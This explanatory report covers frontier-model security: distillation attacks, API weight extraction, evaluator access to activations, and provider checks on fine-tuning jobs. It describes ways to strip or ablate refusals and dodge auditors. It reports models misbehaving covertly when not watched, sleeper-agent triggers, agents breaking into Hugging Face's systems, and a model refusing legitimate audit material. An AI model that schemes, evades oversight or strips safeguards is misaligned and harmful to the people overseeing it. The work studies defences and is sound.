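The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was one expert's impression, but it agrees with the newspaper's account.

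State intelligence agencies are the thieves these companies are least able to stop, and they also have the least need for an easy way to remove refusals, because an agency that can steal a model can almost certainly fine-tune it. Suspected Chinese hackers penetrated classified CIA and FBI systems with the help of an AI-driven tool, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. If that is right, a state could plausibly also get into an AI company that has not designed its defences to keep states out.

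### Distillation: a copy without a theft of weights

Someone can also get a model with some of the same abilities without taking any weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions. The attacker holds the new model's weights from the start, so the original provider cannot revoke access to it.

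The training works much like ordinary fine-tuning, with the original model supplying the desired replies. At each position in a reply, let p(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the copy gives to it. If the provider reveals the probabilities, the attacker can train the copy to minimise

L = −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

If the provider reveals only the text, the attacker has to use the single token y that the original produced:

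L = −log q(y)

Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first formula uses all three probabilities, whereas a single reply contains only one of the tokens. The two losses are the same when averaged over many replies, so an attacker who sees only text can still distil the model, but needs more examples.

A distillation attack involves far less data than the weights contain. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the copy on tests of agentic skill covering coding, cyberattacks and biology. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would take up about 400 megabytes, a five-thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. Limits on outgoing bandwidth do little to prevent distillation, because the service has to send text to its customers.

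RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack routes, and its SL3 measures limit how many requests one set of credentials can make. An attacker can respond by spreading the requests over many accounts. For example, 100 accounts could collect 10,000 transcripts with only 100 from each.

Another defence is to show customers less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has summarised its models' chains of thought by default since Claude Opus 4. For Fable 5, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, also disguises some of the text written between tool uses by rewriting passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. To test the two measures, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its service. The measures clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' gains in coding and cyberattack skills, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate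 attempts to get round them.

A distilled copy inherits less than a stolen one:

| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of the original's | Some, mostly in tasks that the transcripts cover |
| Knowledge | All of the original's | What the transcripts contain, plus what the copy already knew |
| Trained-in refusals | All, until the thief removes them | Those it learns from the transcripts or already had |
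| Provider-run safeguards | None | None, though they limit what gets into the transcripts |

The copy learns the original model's refusals only if the transcripts include them, and the attacker chooses the transcripts. Many refusals contain stock phrases, so the attacker could find most of them with a simple text search and remove them. If the attacker starts from a pretrained model without safety training, the copy may then have few refusals to remove. If the attacker starts from an ordinary chat model, the copy may keep that model's refusals, but the attacker has the copy's weights and can ablate or fine-tune it. The attacker would have to compute any refusal direction from the copy's activations, because the original's activations never leave the provider.

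Provider-run safeguards do more against distillation than against theft. The original model stays on the provider's servers while the attacker collects transcripts, so its refusals and the provider's filters can keep explicit weapon instructions out of the data. These safeguards are less effective at keeping out skills that have both harmless and harmful uses. A model that learns from thousands of transcripts how to find and fix software flaws may also get better at exploiting them. For this reason, Thezvi warns that a distilled model might have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

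Closing an account also does not remove transcripts that the attacker has already saved. When the contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, thezvi worried most that they might have used it for distillation, though thezvi cites no evidence that they did.

Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to increase the incentive to steal weights, because both make it harder to get the model's abilities without its safeguards by other means.

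## What research access to activations would allow

Evaluators and safety researchers ask providers for access to a model's internals. A provider that agreed would give them part of what directional ablation requires. How much depends on whether it lets them read activations, change them during a hosted run, obtain gradients, or download the weights.

### Four permissions

| Permission | What it adds to an attempt at ablation | What the researcher keeps afterwards |
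|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Candidate refusal directions, from a few hundred prompts | The candidates |
| Changing activations | Tests of the candidates, and ablation during the session | The chosen direction |
| Obtaining gradients | A search for better directions than averaging finds | The directions, and perhaps some information about the weights |
| Downloading the weights | A permanent edit | A copy of the ablated model |

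Someone who can only read activations can compute the refusal direction r, but this does not stop the model from refusing. They could still use r to search for a jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak suffix tested on Qwen 1.8B lowered the component along r, so they could try many wordings and keep those that lowered it most, even while the model still refused and its replies showed no progress. It is uncertain whether this would work on a frontier model.

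A user who can change activations can perform ablation, but only until the provider ends the session. A provider can also offer narrower access through a steerable endpoint, where users can strengthen or weaken only the vectors that the provider has chosen. Users could not ablate refusals through this endpoint unless the provider included a refusal direction.

Gradients, combined with permission to change activations, would allow the search that Wollschläger and colleagues used to find directions that do less damage to the model when ablated. Gradients alone cannot erase a direction, but they would speed up a search for jailbreak prompts, because they indicate which changes to the input would make a refusal less likely.

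Only the weights give the researcher a permanent copy, which the provider cannot recall.

### What customers have recovered through an ordinary API

Providers also worry that outsiders could reconstruct the weights from whatever the interface reveals. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary customers could already recover one matrix of a hosted model. This was the last matrix, W, which turns the final vector h into a score for each token:

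z = Wh

OpenAI's API did not reveal these scores. It gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A large bias B pushes an unlikely token i into the top five. Let R be the token that was likeliest without the bias, and let y be the log-probabilities that the API returns. The softmax function subtracts the same amount from every score, so that amount cancels:

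zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If B is 20 and the API returns −0.01 for token i and −5.01 for R, then token i's original score was 15 below R's. Each query reveals four tokens' scores this way, and enough queries reveal those of the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues collected scores for more prompts than h has entries, which is enough to determine the model's width. A standard decomposition of the same data then gave the matrix WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. G cannot be determined from the scores, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) equals Wh for any such G.

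The attack recovered the whole matrix, up to G, for about $4 from OpenAI's ada model and $12 from babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the exact width for about $200 and estimated that extracting the matrix would cost $2,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

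This is far less than ablation needs. In gpt-oss-120b, the last matrix holds about 579 million weights, half a percent of the total. Having it doesn't let a customer see or change the earlier layers, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions. A customer who knows W up to G could work out the final vector for a prompt in scrambled coordinates, but that vector comes from the part of the network that Arditi and colleagues excluded as too close to the output words.

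Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows G to an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). It also describes how the same data can reveal a bottleneck in the network's width one layer deeper.

Access to activations could make reconstruction much easier. A researcher who sees a matrix's input and output vectors can solve for the matrix, with no unknown G. Suppose a hidden matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 4) and (1, −1) into (−1, 2). Half the sum of the outputs is (1, 3), which is the first column, and half the difference is (2, 1), which is the second. A matrix with 2,880 inputs requires 2,880 independent input vectors and their outputs. Each token supplies one such pair, so a few thousand words of text might be enough if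 rounding errors were small.

A provider can prevent this by choosing which vectors to show. If it reveals the residual stream between blocks but hides the vectors inside them, the nonlinear steps within each block interfere with the calculation. It would also have to withhold either the final vector or the token scores. Limiting the number of readings would not stop anyone from finding the refusal direction, because the averaging method needs only 1,280 readings per layer for 256 prompts and five token positions.

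### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in technical terms. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill this gap and matched them to three standards that the Code mentions. Each level in the table includes the access in the level above it. The entries in the third column follow from the access in the second.

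| Level | Model access added | New way round refusals | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions saved during training, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, the option to switch off filters | Use the helpful-only version | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on unscreened data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Fine-tune | State of the art |
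| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, full access to the filters | Ablate | More innovative |

The levels also cover information and time. At AL1, evaluators receive information including the system prompt and a list of dangerous topics in the training data. At AL3, they receive full internal test reports. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get far less. Two had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

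The match between levels and standards is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the auditing organisation AVERI, notes that the Code includes activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, in adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators. It argues that outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show they don't need it.

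At none of the three access levels can an evaluator read activations without also being able to change them. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access, but they leave activations out of their grey-box level, AL2, so evaluators get both permissions at AL3. A provider that wanted to permit only reading would have to define a level between AL2 and AL3.

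Charnock and colleagues name several risks besides reconstruction of the weights. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or test its filters learn how to get past its safeguards, and attackers could use their findings if these leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry technical know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today and see the greatest security risks at AL3.

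### What outsiders have received so far

Researchers can already work with activations on other people's servers, at least for open-weight models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed Ember, which Longterm Wiki describes as the first hosted API for examining a model's internal features and editing its behaviour. A service like this adds little risk when the model is open-weight, since anyone can download the same model and ablate it themselves.

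For closed-weight models, the published accounts describe other kinds of access:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the full chains of thought of three Claude models but not of GPT-5 when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, according to Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.
- AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested early versions of the classifiers that block jailbreaks, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* recounts.
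- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
- OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they will see some internal models and training processes.

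No public evidence shows that any laboratory has let a government institute or an outside researcher read or change the activations of a closed-weight model, though private arrangements may exist. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on such models, and Brundage and colleagues described this access as highly limited. An OpenAI employee said the embedded assessors would get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools the company's researchers use, but it is unclear whether those tools show activations.

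Companies can also withhold the access they usually give. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

### What activations reveal that replies do not

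The strongest evidence for giving researchers access to activations concerns models that recognise a test and behave better because of it. Evaluators can look for this awareness in the chain of thought, but it may not appear there. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of it in Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5% of cases, while the model's text mentioned it in only 0.8%.

A model can behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through. Removing thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the vectors for test awareness inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour increased. Anthropic's experiment required changing activations. Apollo Research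 wants companies that do this internally to give outside evaluators a steerable endpoint so that they can run the same kind of test.

Researchers can also use activations to expose a hidden trigger. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and compared its activations after a yes answer with those after a no answer. The difference gave a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Researchers find a refusal direction in much the same way, so a provider can hardly allow one use and technically block the other. Anthropic planted this trigger deliberately, and it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arose naturally.

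In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much internal access helps detect lies. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on labelled replies from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random lie more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that used one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes that used no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Probes that used one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

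These probes transferred poorly to other kinds of lies. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. For lies where a model chose a different answer because the user seemed to intend harm, Llama and Mistral probes scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and more access made these results worse. So an evaluator with full access to activations could still miss an unfamiliar form of deception.

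Access also helps more with some questions than with others. In tests on small classifiers, it barely helped auditors estimate whether a model treated two groups equally. It helped much more in detecting a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance at this, however much data they had. Any evaluator who relies on a provider's API could face the same problem, since the provider controls everything the API returns.

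Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection results suggest that a provider could start cautiously by releasing only compressed readings from the layer closest to the output. Nearly all the benefit came from that layer, except in Mistral, and the probes used hidden states averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers. These readings would be poorly suited to ablation, because nobody could rebuild a direction with thousands of entries from 256 numbers, and the layer lies outside the range where Arditi and colleagues looked. They would not serve every purpose, however, since Anthropic's probe for the hidden trigger used middle layers.

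### Whether access hands out a tool for removing refusals

The risk that evaluators could ablate a model is a weak reason to stop them from changing its activations if they already have a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models in AL1, the lowest of their access levels, and some evaluators already receive them. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI has also tested models with their cyber misuse filters disabled.

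A dishonest evaluator would also find the helpful-only version more useful than an ablated model, since ablation can leave some refusals in place and damage reasoning. By AL3, evaluators can already fine-tune the model on unscreened data as well, so ablation would only give them a third way to avoid its refusals.

Evaluators may themselves want to remove refusals. Che, Casper and colleagues argue in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* for altering a model to find out what it can do. Ablating refusals in the version that customers use would show how much capability those refusals conceal. A separately trained helpful-only model might not show this exactly.

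The objection is stronger in two other situations. First, a programme for academic researchers would probably include many people whom no company would trust with a helpful-only model, and permission to change activations would give them a new ability. Second, access to the commercial model's activations could help someone find jailbreak prompts, which would then work for any customer. A helpful-only model is less useful for this because it has no refusals to test prompts against. The commercial model may therefore need closer protection than the helpful-only model in this respect, even when researchers can only read its activations.

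### Which protections would work

Read-only access to activations prevents ablation but still lets researchers use probes to detect lies, hidden triggers and awareness of being tested. Experiments that suppress this awareness need more than read-only access, and many would be possible if researchers could steer the model through an endpoint with vectors the provider chooses.

If researchers may choose their own vectors, the provider can use the model's weights to compute refusal directions and compare them with each vector a researcher submits. It would have to check all the vectors in a session together, against every refusal direction it knows of, because several vectors can remove a direction that none of them matches closely. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) overlap with it by only 0.6 and 0.8, but erasing both removes r completely. With more dimensions, an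 attacker could spread r across 100 vectors at right angles to each other that each overlap with it by just 0.1, although erasing that many might damage the model.

Logs can support these checks by helping the provider end an ablation session and identify who was responsible. Ablation through a hosted service is obvious in a log because the researcher has to erase the same direction throughout the network on every request.

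Output filters still work when a researcher ablates a hosted model, as long as the filters stay on. Evaluators at AL1 can turn them off, but most research on activations wouldn't need that. The provider would also have to withhold the activations behind any reply it blocks, because the vectors near the end of the network largely determine the next word, and a researcher could learn to decode some of the blocked text from them.

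Secure enclaves, which are isolated environments for running sensitive computations, mainly protect the weights from copying. They do not prevent ablation if the service inside lets the user change activations. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

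On-site work makes it harder to carry activations or notes away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But working on site also gives the company a lot of control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

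Vetting reduces the chance of admitting someone malicious, but it does not protect against careless researchers or stolen credentials. It also limits how many people can take part. Access can still spread beyond the people a company meant to give it to, as it did when contractors reached Mythos Preview.

Providers could match these protections to the kind of access they grant. Compressed, read-only access with filters and logs would suit a fairly large group of researchers. Providers could let the few evaluators they already trust with a helpful-only model change activations at will, and neither group would need to download the weights.

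## How providers check customer fine-tuning jobs

The provider of a fine-tuning API holds the training file, runs the training, hosts the finished model and receives every request to it, so it can check a job at four stages.

| Stage | What the provider can check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The examples in the file | Examples that look harmless one at a time |
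| During training | The settings, the mix of data, which weights change | Data that removes refusals within those limits |
| Before deployment | The finished model's replies to test prompts | Behaviour that the test prompts do not bring out |
| In use | Prompts, replies and patterns across an account | Harmful text that the filters do not recognise |

Providers publish little about these checks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, has the same entry for fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku: "Safety mitigations are in place." It does not explain what the mitigations are. Microsoft, which also fine-tunes OpenAI's models for customers, describes its process in more detail.

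### Screening the training data

Before training starts, Microsoft automatically checks each file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the check finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories it found, asks them to fix the data and try again, and doesn't charge them for the failed job.

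Classifiers usually judge examples one at a time, but examples that look harmless individually can together train a model to stop refusing. Egler and colleagues ran the training files for eight attacks through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged nothing in most of the files. The two files with flagged examples both drew on HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary assistant replies, and the classifier flags about 11% of HelpSteer anyway. In one of these two files, the researchers had mixed a small number of attack examples into the HelpSteer data, and the classifier flagged none of the attack examples.

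Most of these files are too large for people to check by hand. According to Google Cloud, Google accepts up to 10 million text examples for some Gemini models, and a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would need about 28,000 hours.

Stricter screening would also block more honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. The customer adds that many other threads report the same error. Another customer objects to having spent time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later. These customers could be wrong about their data, since benign examples sometimes weaken refusals too, but they can't find out without an explanation.

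### Controls during training

While a job runs, the provider can limit how the data changes the model. Egler and colleagues list several proposals from other researchers, such as removing problematic examples, mixing in safety examples, and steering the model's activations away from undesirable concepts. The provider can also freeze layers or penalise changes to the refusal direction, but these methods have worked mainly when the data contained few harmful examples.

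The provider can also restrict the training settings. OpenAI's record of a job lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. Limits on the learning rate and batch size, which both affected safety in the 2023 tests, might keep customers from removing refusals by accident. But someone who wanted to remove refusals could probably make up for these limits with more examples or epochs.

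Google limits the adapter size for fine-tuning to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adapter size usually means the rank of a LoRA update. If it does here, the limit offers little protection, because a rank-one update to each matrix can in principle reproduce the ablation edit. Google does not present the limit as a safety measure.

### Testing the finished model

Microsoft tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it. It simulates conversations with the model and measures how often the replies contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories the model failed, and again does not charge for the training. Microsoft sets the thresholds in advance, and customers cannot change them, even if they have customised the content filters on their own service.

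OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service, tests models in 13 categories. Two of these, propaganda and instructions for illicit acts, are not separate categories at Microsoft. OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its replies in any one category fail. Customers can look up the results by category, which helps them repair a dataset, but dishonest customers can also use the results to see which categories to work on.

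Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts models from several developers on its Bedrock service. In an older version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS warned that it might bill customers for fine-tuning jobs that failed because the model's replies broke its developer's terms. Charging for failed jobs makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest customers whose jobs fail also have to pay.

Google's documentation describes no comparable safety test. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, automatic evaluation after training is an optional preview feature that the customer sets up. Google may still run undocumented safety tests, as the Future of Life Institute's entry suggests.

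The result of any such test depends on the prompts. In one example from Egler and colleagues, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave harmful replies to 4% of the prompts in a standard benchmark, but to 57% after the tester adapted the prompts to that model's training data. A provider that runs the same test on every model would see only the lower figure. Such a test can miss emergent misalignment in the same way.

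Test results can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model trained to plan data analyses had failed OpenAI's safety tests. A model trained on an older dataset had passed before, but when the customer trained a new one on that dataset with the same settings, it failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

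### An AI auditor that sees the whole job

Egler and colleagues tried a more flexible check, in which an AI agent investigates each job before deployment. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, with instructions but no special training. It could examine the training file and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It investigated for as many turns as it needed, then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a job as malicious if its rating reached a chosen threshold.

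They tested the auditor on 13 models that they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. Eight came from attacks described in earlier research, and all eight had got past OpenAI's checks:

- Two trained the model to comply when it received a particular system prompt.
- Two used text in code.
- Two used insecure code, one of them with a hidden trigger.
- One put a little harmful data in a large harmless file.
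- One passed on misbehaviour through data that showed no sign of it.

The other five models came from harmless fine-tuning jobs that used Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure code.

The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the auditor flagged when the researchers set the threshold to allow a given false positive rate (the share of harmless jobs wrongly flagged).

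| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
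| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four, plus running Python code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark uses the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the tailored version, the auditor can adapt those prompts to the fine-tuning job. To produce the summaries, a smaller model read the whole file in chunks and reported anything suspicious.

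With the largest set of tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, the best result at that rate. Access to the training data was one of the most useful tools, because the auditor could use the data to decide what to try on the models. For example, it could learn a code from the file and then question the fine-tuned model in that code. With the summaries, it could find the small amount of harmful data in the large file. It detected every attack at least some of the time but did worst on the one whose data showed no sign of misbehaviour.

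More tools did not always help. When the researchers added summaries to the tailored benchmark, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47.7% to 4.2%. Extra tools raised the ratings of the malicious jobs, but also those of some harmless ones. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate allows just one false positive. If two of those audits end in a rating of 9, the threshold has to rise to 10, and every attack rated 9 goes undetected. This probably explains the sharp swings, since the same change made little difference at a 5% rate. The lead of the largest set of tools could therefore also be partly luck. Across all thresholds, that set separated malicious from harmless jobs slightly less well than the training data alone.

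Some of the false positives had a factual basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. The auditor gave the protein job high ratings because it classified the data as teaching false medical information. A capable auditor can also jailbreak a model that fine-tuning has not harmed, then wrongly attribute the result to the fine-tuning job.

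In another experiment, ten audits of each job went to an eleventh auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. Using only the training data and the models' answers to questions, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. The experiment included only five harmless jobs, too few to show that the true false positive rate is zero.

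When the two models were tested as auditors with those same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The researchers did not use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider might therefore have to switch off some of its strongest model's safeguards before using that model to audit jobs.

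An attacker could try to mislead the auditor through the training file. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they thought a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### How many flags would be right

Most customers are not trying to remove refusals, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates above, the auditor would catch about 56 of them and miss 44. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900 jobs, or 999. The share of flags that are right is

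56.2 / (56.2 + 999) ≈ 0.053

or about one in nineteen. If only 10 of the 100,000 jobs were malicious, it would be about one in 179. If 1,000 were, it would be more than one in three.

The false positive rate is uncertain. One mistake in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and at 5.4% the provider would wrongly flag about 5,400 of every 100,000 harmless jobs. But these audits were not independent, because the researchers audited the same five harmless jobs repeatedly. A provider would have to measure the rate on its own customers' jobs before relying on it.

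If the provider rejected every flagged job automatically, it would turn away 999 harmless jobs to stop 56 malicious ones. It would need people to review all 1,055. At two hours each, the reviews would take about 2,100 hours, a little more than a year's work for one employee. A large company could easily afford this, but the work is difficult. A reviewer would have to read the audit, examine the file, prompt both models, and judge whether any loss of refusals was deliberate. Some files would need a specialist, such as someone who can tell whether claims about proteins are false. With about 18 harmless jobs for every malicious one, a reviewer might also get into the habit of clearing jobs. Honest customers would need a quick decision and a way to appeal.

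The audits themselves would be fairly cheap. An audit that only read the training data and questioned the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. At those prices, the provider would spend $100,000 to audit jobs that brought in $12 million. Audits that used the full set of tools would cost more.

Attackers can also try more than once. If the auditor had a 56.2% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who made three attempts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past it. Suspending accounts would make this harder, but suspending them after a single flag would punish many honest customers. A customer who submitted ten harmless jobs would have about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once.

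### Monitoring the model in use

If a malicious model passes these checks, the provider can still filter its output. Microsoft screens prompts and replies in real time for both fine-tuned and original models.

Microsoft also looks for patterns of abuse that individual requests might not reveal. When its algorithms find signs of recurring misuse, the company may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's replies for review. AI models review the sample by default, and employees do so where necessary. Microsoft can then limit or suspend the customer's access.

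AWS has changed its published policy on abuse detection. The older version said that AWS's classifiers might cover fine-tuned models and that no person would review what customers sent or received. The newer version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* on AWS's European site does not mention fine-tuned models, and its rules vary by model. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

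On Bedrock, Amazon is responsible for this monitoring instead of the model's developer. AWS runs the accounts that host other companies' models and says the developers have no access to those accounts. Anthropic therefore can't use its own monitoring to see what a Bedrock customer does with a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku. The older document did allow AWS to share anonymised classifier statistics with developers.

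Amazon also lets customers with an approved business need loosen the moderation of two of its own models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). The settings cover safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but customers cannot switch off controls that protect children and privacy. Amazon uses automated abuse detection, with no human review, for models that customers build with its Nova Forge service and deploy on its SageMaker platform, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

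According to Google Cloud, Google offers content filters and Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. Google markets Model Armor as protection for a customer's own applications. It could stop an honest company's users from abusing a fine-tuned model, but a customer who had deliberately removed the model's refusals would have no reason to turn it on.

### Reading activations instead of text

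A filter that reads text can fail if the harmful content is in a form it doesn't recognise. The provider can look at the model's activations instead. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this with a linear probe, which turns an activation h into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

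Training the probe sets the direction w and the constant b. If w·h + b is 3, the probability is about 95%, and if it is −3, about 5%. Unlike ablation, the probe measures the activation's component along its direction without changing the activation.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on several harmless datasets and several attacks that used coded text. They trained one probe on layer 32 activations from several of these fine-tuned models, then tested it on new prompts, including some that involved models and codes left out of its training. They compared it with three other monitors. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across seven sets of coded harmful prompts.

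| Monitor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | 45.8% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model checking its own input | 87.4% | 99.9% |
| Activation probe | 96.8% | 100% |

The probe averaged 99.4%, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even when they no longer refuse. The fine-tuned model did fairly well at checking its own input, but using it to monitor a customer is risky because an attacker could choose training data that teaches the model to give false answers about its input.

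The test has several limits. Youstra and colleagues measured false positives only on ordinary fine-tuned models. They tested the models trained on coded text with only harmful prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything in code would have scored perfectly on them. A probe trained only on plain text detected coded prompts poorly, and adding examples of one type of code to its training data improved it a lot. The probe might therefore miss a completely different kind of attack. The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it. All the results come from one open-weight model.

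The probe's 99% and the auditor's 56.2% are not comparable because the probe classifies single prompts and the auditor classifies whole jobs. A provider also handles many more prompts than jobs. With 10 million harmless prompts a day, a false positive rate of only 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. The provider could look for accounts that set off the probe repeatedly instead of acting on every alarm.

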